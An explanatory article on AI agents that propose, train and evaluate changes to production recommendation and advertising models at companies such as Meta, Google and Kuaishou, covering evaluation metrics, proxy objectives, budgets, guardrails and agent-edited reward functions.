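# Autonomous AI agents that design and improve production machine-learning models

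## How advertising and recommendation models are built and improved

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection to show a particular person, such as the next video, the top hotels in a search or the posts in a feed. Advertising systems make the same kind of choice among ads. Both rely on machine-learning models, which learn from records of past behavior to predict what people will do next. Engineers have mostly improved these models by hand, one experiment at a time. Since early 2026, Google, Meta, Kuaishou and several other companies have described AI agents that do much of this work on systems with real users. An agent proposes a change to a model, writes the code, trains the changed model and tests it. At some companies it also starts the live experiment.

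### From millions of items to one screen

A large platform has a fraction of a second to choose what to show from millions of items. Running the best model on every item would take too long, so engineers split the job into stages. The first stage, retrieval, uses fast methods to select perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand plausible items, such as videos that resemble ones the person has already watched. A larger, slower ranking model then scores only those items, and the system orders them by score. Advertising systems often have more than two stages. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), an account of work at Meta, describes a cascade with a deep neural network at each stage.

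A ranking model typically estimates how likely a person is to take various actions on each item. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a model for hotel search at the travel company Trip.com. Its inputs are the search, some measured attributes of the user and the query, and chronological lists of the user's past interactions with hotels. It predicts ten signals of behavior, including clicks and conversions (the actions the business ultimately wants, such as bookings). According to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), YouTube's ranking model estimates the long-term value of showing videos in a given order, using a reward that engineers construct from what people do during a session.

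A company usually needs several models, because an advertiser who pays for purchases needs a different prediction from one who pays for views, and people behave differently on each surface (a place in an app where items appear). Gao and colleagues report that Meta has dozens of ads ranking models, each built for its own objective, surface and segment of ads, with its own training data, input features, architecture and infrastructure limits. Applying a proven idea from one model to another therefore takes considerable effort. Tencent has the same problem across product lines. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes recommenders for telecom payments, wealth-management products and credit cards that run side by side with different definitions of success.

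Meta has since centralized part of this work. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a single large model that learns from all of the company's ad surfaces, where each surface and objective previously had its own prediction system. Because the large model is too slow and expensive to answer every request, Meta transfers what the large model has learned to smaller models that serve users. Those smaller models still have to be maintained and improved.

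### Log loss and normalized entropy

Before showing a changed model to anyone, engineers check its predictions against logged behavior. The basic measure of error is log loss. Take *N* past occasions on which a person saw an item. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the person clicked and 0 otherwise, and let *pᵢ* be the probability of a click that the model predicted. Then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

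Log loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A predicted click probability of 2% gives a loss of 3.91 nats if the person clicks and only 0.02 if the person does not, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

Raw log loss is hard to compare across models, because it depends on how common clicks are. Normalized entropy (NE) corrects for this. It divides the average log loss by the entropy of the average click rate *p̄*:

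$$\text{NE} = \frac{\text{log loss}}{-\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right]}$$

Normalized entropy divides a model's log loss by that of a crude model that predicts the average rate every time. With a 2% click rate, the crude model's log loss is 0.02 × 3.912 + 0.98 × 0.0202, or about 0.098 nats. A model with a log loss of 0.078 on the same data has a normalized entropy of about 0.80, so its log loss is about a fifth lower than the crude model's. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that scores above 1 is worse than predicting the average. Raw log loss can mislead when click rates differ. On a surface where only 0.5% of views lead to a click, the crude model has a log loss of 0.031, much lower than 0.078, even though it can't tell which views will lead to clicks.

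Real values are in this range. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that a Meta model that ranks search suggestions started at 0.7056 for clicks and 0.6421 for what people do next with the content.

Some teams prefer AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Trip.com's team averages six AUC figures. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike log loss, it would not change if a model doubled every probability. That error might do little harm in a feed, but it would distort prices in an ad auction, which usually weights an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click.

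### The engineer's cycle

Gao and colleagues describe how an engineer improves one ads model by hand. The engineer first reads recent papers, internal proposals and the model's training history, then picks a technique and decides how many variants the computing budget allows. The choice depends heavily on the engineer's own knowledge of the model and the field.

At YouTube, a typical code change touches about ten lines of a model definition that runs to around a thousand, though the engineer has to avoid breaking other software that depends on the model. Wang and colleagues estimate that manual work there yields one to ten experiments a week, each taking one to ten hours of engineering time.

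Training comes next. It takes hours at YouTube and, according to Meta's (2026) post on the Ranking Engineer Agent (REA), hours or days for Meta's ads models. Early runs of the search-suggestion model took roughly six to ten hours to train and evaluate. In the later campaign, each job ran on 64 graphics processors, and the median time from submitting a job to reading its results was 3.54 hours. Jobs also fail, often for reasons unrelated to the idea, such as a data fault or another team taking the machines, and the engineer has to notice and restart them.

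Offline evaluation then compares the candidate with the baseline on logged data held out from training. Because a better average is not enough, the engineer also checks whether the candidate got worse for any groups of users or ads, and whether the difference from the baseline is larger than the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

Candidates that pass go to an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one. This is the slow part of the process because useful online feedback takes days or weeks. The test of Meta's search-suggestion model, for example, ran for about a week. Engineers track the metrics they hope to raise and guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit.

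The last step is launch review. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this step at DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. Reviewers look at the offline evidence, the online effects, the guardrails and whether the implementation is ready, then decide whether the change goes to all users.

Gao and colleagues report that one iteration on one model takes several weeks from idea to proposal. *AgentX* (2026) also reports a release cycle of weeks at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Trip.com's engineers needed about a month for one redesign, including some infrastructure work that later versions reused. Training takes only a few hours, so these figures suggest that much of the delay comes from waiting and from passing work between people and tools. Zhang and colleagues identify these repeated handoffs as the bottleneck. An agent can reduce the delay from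 handoffs, but it still has to wait for a week of user behavior to accumulate.

### Why the gains get smaller

Mature systems improve by fractions of a percent. On one main YouTube surface, the agents' statistically significant gains ranged from 0.09% to 0.21% on the surface's own metric and were 0.05% or 0.06% on the YouTube-wide metric. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric. On a second surface, one architectural change produced a gain of 1.10%, possibly because that surface had more room for improvement.

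The large improvements to a ranking model come early, from changes such as adding an informative signal that the model lacked. Later ideas tend to overlap with what the model already does. Normalized entropy also cannot fall to zero, because nobody's next click is fully predictable from the data. Zhang and colleagues add that the number of plausible ideas grows while the expected gain from each shrinks, which makes every further improvement harder to find. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single month. Their agent completed 1,097 candidate experiments and lowered a weighted normalized entropy from 0.6611 to 0.6388, but progress leveled off after the early gains.

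Companies keep improving these models because even a small percentage gain is valuable in a very large business. At Trip.com, an offline gain of 0.001 in AUC has historically corresponded to a rise of about 0.1% in the conversion rate. At Kuaishou, three agent workers produced ten launchable changes in three weeks. *AgentX* reports that the result was a 0.561% gain in time spent in the app and more than RMB 100 million in annualized revenue.

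When each gain is small, many possible improvements also go untried. A team with dozens of models and a long list of techniques can test only a few of the possible pairings, and the less important models get little attention even when a proven technique is already in use on another model. Gao and colleagues argue that the pace of human iteration now limits progress more than the quality of any single invention does. If they are right, a system that produces only ordinary ideas could still be useful, provided it tries enough of them.

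### What AutoML could and could not do

Engineers tried to automate parts of this cycle before today's language models existed. AutoML (automated machine learning) mostly tuned settings. An engineer lists the adjustable numbers, such as the learning rate (how much the model changes at each training step), and gives a range for each. A search program then trains many versions, using earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Google's Vizier, from 2017, is a well-known example. Neural architecture search applied the same approach to a model's structure, assembling networks from a list of building blocks. Recommender teams used related methods to decide which features to combine and how many numbers should represent each user or item.

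These methods choose well among the options they are given. If an engineer offers five learning rates, four layer widths and three activation functions, the search can try all 60 combinations and may find a real improvement, but it can't find anything outside those 60. Wang and colleagues call such a set of options a "predefined menu". One design their agent found at YouTube replaced a plain stack of layers with two branches, one of which multiplies the other's output to control how much of it gets through. A search could find that design only if someone had already thought of it and added it to the options. The same is true of a new definition of what the recommender should reward, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a hypothesis about why a particular system should improve.

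Still, a conventional search could have found a fair amount of what agents have found, had anyone thought to include the right settings. The largest single contribution in Li and colleagues' campaign came from lowering one setting, which softens the yes-or-no labels in the training data, from 0.02 to 0.005. On the main YouTube surface, retuning four numbers in an existing reward formula produced the highest estimated gain, ahead of the two-branch design. In such cases, the language model's contribution may have been choosing which settings to adjust.

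### From Kaggle competitions to live systems

An agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act, read the result and act again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory, checks the work, sets permissions and determines what happens next. Unlike a coding assistant, an agent keeps working through training runs that last for days. An assistant can draft a hypothesis or explain a log, as Meta's post on REA points out, but an engineer still has to decide on the next step and keep a long job moving.

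Researchers first measured such agents on competitions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI benchmark, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent receives the task description and the data and has 24 hours to submit predictions. It earns the medal that a human entrant with the same score would have won; in contests with a thousand or more teams, bronze means the top 10%. The best agent of October 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of the contests. Results at that time depended heavily on the harness. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests with a harness built for Kaggle and in 0.8% with a general-purpose one, where the agent often gave up early or filled its memory with long files.

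Scores then rose quickly. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treated the agent as a search through possible solutions and varied both the search rule and the kinds of edit it could make. The best combination raised the medal rate on an easier subset of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) had the agent search the web for suitable models, then identify the block of code that mattered most and refine only that block. It won medals in 64% of the contests it attempted. On the full set of 75 contests, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reached 70.2% within 24 hours. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reached 76.0% within 48 hours, and *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reached 78.2% by having two different language models take turns.

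By then, elaborate harnesses no longer clearly helped. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several harnesses given the same language model, hardware and time. A single long session with a few simple tools matched or beat four published systems with every strong model tested. With GLM 5.2, one of those models, the single session won medals in 62.5% of 30 contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four systems.

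Engineers who work on production systems tend to report the opposite. Li and colleagues hold that the design of the loop matters as much as the language model, although they used only one model and acknowledge that they cannot compare the two. Gao and colleagues have firmer evidence, having tested three setups on practical questions about one of Meta's ranking models. An agent with Meta-specific skills and knowledge got 68% right, an agent with general machine-learning tools 16%, and a language model alone 8%. These findings are compatible. A Kaggle task comes with its data, its instructions and a machine to run on, and a strong model can manage the rest. In production, the model also needs information about how the company schedules jobs and where the metrics are.

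The production agent also has to beat a model that specialists have tuned for years, whereas the Kaggle agent starts from nothing and works toward a fixed score on fixed data. The production agent's ultimate goal, such as user satisfaction, can be measured only in live tests, where results are late and very noisy, and business priorities can change in the meantime.

The table lists the main published systems in the order they appeared. They differ most in where the agent's work ends. Some agents hand a finished proposal to engineers, while YouTube's and Kuaishou's also run the live experiment. All of the systems involve people at some stage. Meta's REA and A-MLE may not be independent efforts, since many of the engineers Meta credits for REA also co-wrote the A-MLE paper.

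| System | Company | Published | Steps the agent performs | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving recommendation system | Google (YouTube) | February 2026 | Idea, code, training, offline evaluation, A/B test | Wang and colleagues |
| Ranking Engineer Agent (REA) | Meta | March 2026 | Idea, experiment plan, training, repair of failed jobs, analysis of results | Meta |
| AI Co-Scientist | Trip.com | March 2026 | Idea, code, training, offline evaluation | Wu and Hsieh |
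| AgentX | Kuaishou | June 2026 | Idea, code, A/B test, analysis of results, revision of the agents' own instructions | *AgentX* |
| RecSys Factory | Tencent | August 2026 | Decisions at set points in fixed pipelines, from preparing data and training to explaining A/B results | Ao and colleagues |
| AutoLR | NetEase | September 2026 | Literature search, idea, code, training, offline evaluation, packaging for engineers | Zhang and colleagues |
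| A-MLE | Meta | September 2026 | Idea, experiment plan, code, training, offline evaluation, written proposal | Gao and colleagues |
| MLE Agents | Meta | November 2026 | Idea, code, training, offline evaluation, decision to keep or reject | Li and colleagues |

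## Setting the agent's goal, limits and budget

Before an agent starts, people have to decide what it should improve, what it must leave alone and how much computing it may use. The goal is the hardest to settle. Live results arrive too slowly to guide each experiment, so the agent needs a score that is available sooner. If that score is a poor measure of the real goal, the agent can spend a month finding changes that raise the score but do nothing for users.

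### YouTube's two-level formulation

Wang and colleagues write the problem as one optimization inside another. At the lower level, ordinary training fits the ranking model to logged data:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi)$$

At the upper level, the agent looks for the configuration whose trained model does best with real users:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi}\, \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

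Here "arg min" means the value that makes the quantity written after it as small as possible, and "arg max" means the value that makes that quantity as large as possible.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| Φ | The configuration: the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the architecture and the definition of the reward |
| 𝒟 | The logs of user behavior that serve as training data |
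| ℒ_proxy | The proxy loss, the error that training minimizes |
| θ*(Φ) | The weights with the lowest proxy loss under configuration Φ |
| ℳ | The north star metrics, which only live users can reveal |
| 𝒢(Φ) | What the configuration uses up, such as training cost |
| *C* | The limit on that use |
| Φ* | The best configuration within the limit |

The two levels need different methods. Training can follow the slope of the proxy loss, which indicates how to adjust each weight. The north star has no such slope, and measuring it takes a live test for each configuration. The agent therefore screens candidates with an offline metric and saves live tests for the best of them. (If the agent may also change the reward, proxy losses are no longer comparable between candidates.)

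People still have to define ℳ and *C*, and at YouTube they do so partly in plain language, in the agents' prompts. The prompt for the agent that generates candidates names one offline metric to minimize and lists the online metrics "in order of importance". The prompt for the agent that picks candidates for live tests adds guardrails, such as a 1% limit on how much a certain metric may rise. The ordered list does not specify how much of the second metric the agent may give up for a gain on the first.

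### Why better offline results can fail online

Companies had reason to distrust offline gains well before agents existed. A 2019 paper from the travel site Booking.com found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's offline improvement and its effect on the conversion rate, according to Data Science Central's summary. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews studies that compared offline tests with field tests or user studies. In most of them, the model that was most accurate offline was not the most successful with users.

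One cause is that logs record how people reacted to the old model's choices, and a new model will make different ones. *Impression Share Prediction* (Malmir, Nassif and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause in Meta's advertising. A model's scores feed an auction, while a pacing system controls how quickly each campaign spends its budget. A new model that gives slightly higher scores to ads aimed at video views can move impressions (times someone sees an ad) away from ads aimed at purchases, even if its predictions are more accurate on average. Two models with the same AUC can divide the impressions very differently, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

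The same team trained a predictor of these shifts on A/B tests of 150 candidate models. For models already in its training data, its error was 49% lower than a constant guess. In the first hour after a new model appeared, it did 20.5% worse than the constant guess, but a second version that also used two hours of recent auction history did 22% better. An agent would need the forecast before the model received any live traffic, which is even harder.

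Some of the gap between offline and online results comes from ordinary faults. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that comparing offline and online scores for the same sessions exposed numerous bugs in the serving software. LinkedIn's engineers also evaluate on the full data, because leaving out some of the items that people ignored inflates offline AUC and weakens its link with online results.

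An offline metric can also predict one kind of behavior well and another badly. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) randomly split live traffic at the online retailer OTTO into five groups, each served by a model with a different balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. Their offline metric was Recall@20, the share of clicked items that the model had placed in its top 20. Over 26.5 million impressions, a 1% rise in Recall@20 came with a 0.9% rise in the click-through rate and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Units sold still rose, so the metric was a reasonable guide to sales but would have misled a team trying to improve its conversion rate.

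The correlation between offline metrics and revenue can also differ between stages of the same system. In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024), it was stronger in pre-ranking than in matching, the earlier stage that makes the first selection of ads. A metric that works for one model therefore needs to be checked again before an agent uses it on another.

### Calibrating the objective against past launches

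A team can make that check by collecting its own past changes that have both offline and online results, then finding which offline metric would have led it to pick the changes that worked online. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Click NE is the normalized entropy for predicting clicks, and downstream NE is the same measure for predicting what people do after the click.

| Past launch | Reduction in click NE | Reduction in downstream NE | Online change in north star |
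|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.001 | +0.01% |
| B | 0.004 | 0.003 | +0.06% |
| C | 0.003 | 0.002 | +0.08% |
| D | 0.002 | 0.005 | +0.21% |
| E | 0.001 | 0.004 | +0.15% |

Five launches make ten pairs. Downstream NE ranks nine of the pairs in the same order as the online results, all except B and C. Click NE does so for only one pair, D and E. Suppose a new candidate X lowers click NE by 0.004 and downstream NE by 0.001, while a new candidate Y lowers click NE by 0.001 and downstream NE by 0.004. An agent with click NE as its goal would choose X, although the past launches suggest that Y would do more for users. If the team gives click NE a weight of 0.3 and downstream NE a weight of 0.7, X scores 0.3 × 0.004 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0019 and Y scores 0.0031, so the agent chooses Y.

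Five launches are weak evidence, though. A metric with no relationship to the online results would order at least nine of the ten pairs correctly about 4% of the time, and a team that tried ten such metrics would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding one that looked this good. The team should also include changes that failed their live tests, because the launches are a selected group that leaves them out.

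Companies with longer records of A/B tests can do better. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses 554 tests to score short-term online metrics as proxies for a long-term metric, the north star. Among the tests in which the north star moved significantly, the score is the number in which the proxy moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction, divided by the total. If the north star moved significantly in 40 tests, and the proxy moved significantly in the same direction in 18 and the opposite direction in 3, the score would be (18 − 3)/40, or 0.375. A proxy scores low if it rarely moves significantly or often moves in the wrong direction. The same calculation would work for offline metrics.

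Once a live test has measured effects on both the proxy and the north star, a team can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a weighted average of the two effects. The proxy gets more weight if its true effects have moved closely with the north star's in past experiments.

The north-star metric can itself be unreliable. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each arm. The platform's north star, short-term profit, was the least reliable of the 70 metrics in the archive. Other platforms may have steadier north stars, but with one this noisy, the difference between launches B and C in the example would be meaningless.

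### Meta's two campaigns on search suggestions

Li and colleagues identify three obstacles to running an agent on a ranking model the size of theirs: each experiment takes hours, offline metrics do not always predict online results, and improvements level off after the early wins. After their first campaign went wrong, they changed the objective for the second, trained candidates in parallel, and gave the agent tighter context, including a list of what had already failed.

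In the first campaign, the agent's goal was to improve AUPRC for clicks (the area under the precision-recall curve), which measures how well a model picks out the few suggestions that people click. The agent tested one candidate at a time. It kept 10 of 64 changes to the model that ranks suggestions before the user types, and 5 of 43 changes to an autocomplete model. But AUPRC gave too much weight to easy predictions, where people used search to go straight to a known destination, and offline gains did not reliably carry over to live users.

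For the second campaign, on the first of those models, the engineers chose a new objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.3 \times \text{click NE} + 0.7 \times \text{downstream NE}$$

The team gave downstream behavior more weight because, in its earlier experiments, better predictions of that behavior had tracked online gains more closely than better click predictions had. A candidate counted as a win only if it beat a comparison run from the same round by at least 0.0005, the average difference the team had previously seen between comparison runs.

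In each round, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 researched ideas, chose about seven changes and wrote the code for each. Over 31 days and 131 rounds, the system completed 1,097 candidates and accepted 325 (29.6%). The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours. Another 2,798 attempts failed or needed a retry, mostly because of temporary infrastructure errors. The final model's click NE was 0.0110 lower than at the start, and its downstream NE was 0.0273 lower.

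The 325 acceptances overstate the progress. If each had contributed at least 0.0005, the objective would have fallen by at least 0.16, about seven times the actual drop of 0.0224. Many of the accepted changes must have overlapped, gone unused or benefited from noise. Li and colleagues advise readers to treat acceptances as "search decisions".

The rise in the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. The rate was 15.6% in the first campaign on the same model, but the two campaigns judged success by different metrics, and a change can improve one while worsening the other. The prompts also changed, and the share of malformed edits fell from 33.8% to 0.8%. The second campaign had a larger search budget and tested about seven candidates per round instead of one. Any of these differences could have raised the rate, and Li and colleagues say the comparison is "not a controlled ablation", meaning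 that it doesn't change one factor at a time. Isolating the effect of the objective would require running both objectives with the same harness, starting model and budget, then comparing the resulting models online.

In a live test of the final model, search volume rose by 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model improved search volume, but one test is not enough to establish how well the new objective predicts online results in general. Li and colleagues describe the effect on downstream engagement only as "directionally positive", even though downstream predictions made up 70% of the objective.

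The new model also made the suggestions appear more slowly, which worsened a guardrail metric. The agent's objective had no term for speed, so the slowdown did not count against the model. In YouTube's notation, latency belonged in 𝒢, but the agent ran without it.

### Budgets and protected metrics

A budget needs a rule for stopping early as well as an upper limit. In Li and colleagues' 31-day campaign, the best model appeared well before the end, and the later rounds brought no further improvement.

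Before it runs anything, Meta's REA drafts an exploration strategy, estimates the total GPU cost and confirms both with an engineer. A typical plan has three phases. In Validation, REA tests ideas separately and in parallel. In Combination, it tests the promising ones together to see whether their gains add up. In Exploitation, it uses the rest of the budget to improve the best candidates further.

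Testing ideas alone before combining the best ones saves a lot of computing. Six ideas can form 63 combinations, counting each idea alone. Testing the six alone and then every combination of the best three takes ten runs. But REA may discard an idea that helps only alongside another, since Validation tests each one by itself.

REA pauses or halts runs when spending reaches an agreed threshold. Within its guardrails, it can drop a job without asking anyone if the job runs out of memory or becomes unstable. It works only on the code for Meta's ads ranking models, and engineers grant its access through a checklist.

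Gao and colleagues define each session of A-MLE, the related Meta system, by a model, an objective and a computing budget. The budget can limit the number of training runs, total computing or elapsed time. The choice matters because under a cap on runs, for example, the agent can make each run larger without using more of its budget.

At NetEase, engineers also write down what the agent may not sacrifice. Zhang and colleagues combine several offline metrics into one weighted score, but a candidate must pass a separate test for every protected metric *k*:

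$$q_k\,\big(m_k^{\text{new}} - m_k^{\text{old}}\big) \ge -\epsilon_k$$

Here *m_k* is the value of the metric before or after the change, *q_k* is +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better, and *ε_k* is the amount of worsening that the engineers will tolerate. The controlling software discards any candidate that fails for even one protected metric, however good its overall score. A rule like this could have prevented the slowdown at Meta if the team could measure latency before launch. The engineers set the evaluation method for the whole session, and the software checks that a proposal does not change it.

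### Turning a vague request into a defined task

An engineer's first request often leaves out much of this, so Kuaishou's *AgentX* first converts the request into a record with six fields, which it calls an intake boundary. The entries in this table are invented as an illustration.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Primary objective | Increase time spent in the app by new users |
| Allowed scope | Ranking in the main feed |
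| Forbidden changes | No change to the number of ads |
| Known guardrails | Reports of unwanted videos must not rise by more than 0.5% |
| Output requirements | Three ranked proposals, each naming the code it would change |
| Unresolved questions | Does "new" mean the first 7 days or the first 30? |

Without the last field, a coding agent would have to guess. AgentX either adopts a cautious default for an open question or turns it into a specific check to carry out first. It also rejects any model proposal that depends on freezing the main part of the model or stopping training early, because Kuaishou's models train continuously on a stream of new data.

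*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system with a more general boundary, a "research sandbox" in which agents may change how a model uses its inputs, but not how upstream systems collect those inputs or what the model has to predict. Each proposal also includes success criteria, written before the experiment runs, which makes it harder to redefine success once the results are in.

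Product managers tend to describe goals as trade-offs, such as keeping a gain on one metric while removing the harm to another. *Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GEARS, a system built at Meta to make such requests testable. GEARS uses the results of an A/B test with several treatments to look for policies that give different treatments to different groups of users. It does not write new models. A language model translates the request into commands that filter and sort a table of possible policies. Further checks reject policies whose gains are not statistically significant or that group users by an unstable trait.

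On 100 instructions drawn from 20 past experiments, GEARS's first choice was correct 94% of the time, but only 40% when it could not run code. Every instruction had an answer that a program could compute, so the benchmark does not measure how well GEARS interprets a vague request. Yun and colleagues also report gains of 0.011% to 0.37% on nine product surfaces. The work of finding a policy fell from one or two weeks to one or two days.

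In one session, a user asked GEARS to keep the gain on one metric while neutralizing the loss on a second. A first filter left 29 policies, and the guardrail on the second metric cut them to 16. GEARS recommended a policy that raised the first metric by 0.832%, or 76% of the gain from the simpler policy it replaced. Its effect on the second metric was −0.026%, plus or minus 0.034.

Whether that policy meets the request depends on how the guardrail is defined. In this session, GEARS required only that the top of the confidence interval be at or above zero, and the policy passed because the top was +0.008%. Elsewhere, Yun and colleagues translate a similar request, "without regressing Metric 2", into a rule that the bottom of the interval must be at or above zero. The same policy would have failed that rule because the bottom was −0.060%. The second rule requires evidence that a policy does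 no harm, not just the absence of clear evidence that it does.

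## Letting an agent change what a recommender is trained to reward

People at YouTube choose the north star metrics and the guardrails, but they let the agent rewrite the reward function, the formula that turns user behavior into the number a ranking model learns to maximize. Unlike a new architecture or optimizer, which helps a model meet the same target more accurately, a new reward function changes the target, so the agent needs another way to tell whether the change is an improvement.

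### Why losses under two rewards are not comparable

Suppose a recommender shows two videos equally often. The first has a sensational title, and 20% of people click on it, but only 10% of those who click say afterward that they were satisfied. The second gets clicks from 12% of people, and 70% of those who click say they were satisfied. A click-only reward gives one point for a click. A click-plus-satisfaction reward adds two more points if the viewer reports being satisfied.

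| | Click-only reward | Click-plus-satisfaction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, sensational video | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average reward, second video | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Video the model ranks first | Sensational | Second |
| Lowest possible loss (mean squared error) | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Both models in the table predict each video's average reward perfectly, but the second model's loss is almost four times as high because its reward varies more from one view to the next. An agent that picked the reward with the lower loss would choose clicks, and the recommender would rank the sensational video first. The agent could get an even lower loss by setting every reward to zero, which any model can predict without error.

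Wang and colleagues likewise note that a YouTube reward combining clicks and satisfaction is harder to learn than one based on clicks alone, so its loss is higher even if it is the better reward. The part of their system that edits rewards therefore does not use the loss to score its candidates.

### How YouTube's reward persona works

YouTube's offline agent has three "personas", one each for the optimizer, the architecture and the reward. Each has its own prompt and tools. Wang and colleagues divided the work because a single agent with the whole codebase in its prompt began to hallucinate at about 400,000 tokens.

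The reward persona first looks for patterns in the user logs by querying them in SQL, a database language. In one example, it hypothesizes that "videos that are shared yield higher watch time" and compares the average watch time of shared and unshared videos. The prompt for the next step includes the query results, the current configuration and the history of past experiments. The persona then edits the code that calculates the training label, and the system trains a model on the new label.

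The persona scores that model with a fixed measure that does not depend on the reward. One such measure is the long-watch correlation, which shows how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watched beyond a certain length of time. Others are correlations with retention (whether people come back) and with repeat viewing. A second agent picks the most promising candidates for live tests. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

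The hypothesis about sharing shows how this process could go wrong. Shared videos may have longer watch times because they are longer, or because devoted fans share them. Neither explanation implies that recommending more of what gets shared would benefit people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, where several participants had found that sharing was associated with lower quality, especially for posts that spread through long chains of shares.

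The long-watch correlation has a similar weakness. It allows a fair comparison between rewards, but it itself measures engagement. If the persona gave watch time more weight in the reward, the resulting model would probably predict long watches better, whether or not viewers were glad they had watched.

### The rewards the agents found

The persona's main discovery was a new factor, *F*, which multiplies the existing formula:

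$$\text{old reward} = (A+B)\times C \qquad\qquad \text{new reward} = F\times(A+B)\times C$$

$$F = \max\!\left(f,\; 1-\frac{\max(0,x)}{c}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues withhold the definitions of *A*, *B*, *C* and *x*, and the values of the constants *f* and *c*. They describe the new signal only as an indication of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. *x* seems to measure some kind of inactivity, since *F* equals 1 when *x* is zero and falls as *x* rises, to a minimum of *f*. For example, if *x* were the number of minutes since the viewer last did anything, with *c* = 10 and *f* = 0.2, a view worth 8 points under the old formula would still be worth 8 for someone who had just acted, but 4 after five minutes and 1.6 after eight minutes or more.

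Multiplying has a stronger effect than adding a bonus for activity would, because it removes much of the credit for a long, passive watch. The formula also treats a missing value of *x* as zero, so a gap in the logs would count as full activity.

For the second change, the agent retuned four numbers in an existing reward formula without adding a new signal. It used only live tests and took two weeks. Engineers had already tried for several months, without success, to find settings that raised both of the metrics below. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

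| Reward change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for the surface |
|---|---|---|
| New factor for active engagement | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
| Four retuned numbers | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |

All four intervals exclude zero, so the agent very probably raised metrics that YouTube's managers care about. Wang and colleagues do not name those metrics, so it is unclear how much they reflect satisfaction. The team also did not check whether a conventional search program could have found the four numbers.

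Another Google team lets agents change what a feed favors without retraining its models. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work on Google Discover, a feed of recommended content. Discover's ranking models predict several outcomes for each item, and a set of weights combines the predictions into one score. The agents propose new weights and, after a person reviews them, test them on live users. New weights in the ranking stage raised two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19% and a diversity metric by 0.06%. In the next stage, which adjusts the mix of items, the engagement metrics rose by 0.21% and 0.29% and diversity by 3.43%.

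Tuning on live metrics avoids the gap between logged and live behavior, but live engagement is still a proxy for user satisfaction. Wu and colleagues, who argue that live tuning avoids the limitations of offline proxies, report no survey of users.

### Engagement and what users say they want

All of these systems risk raising a measurable stand-in for satisfaction without making users better off. Studies of social media feeds provide the best public evidence that this happens.

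Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). For each of 806 users, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

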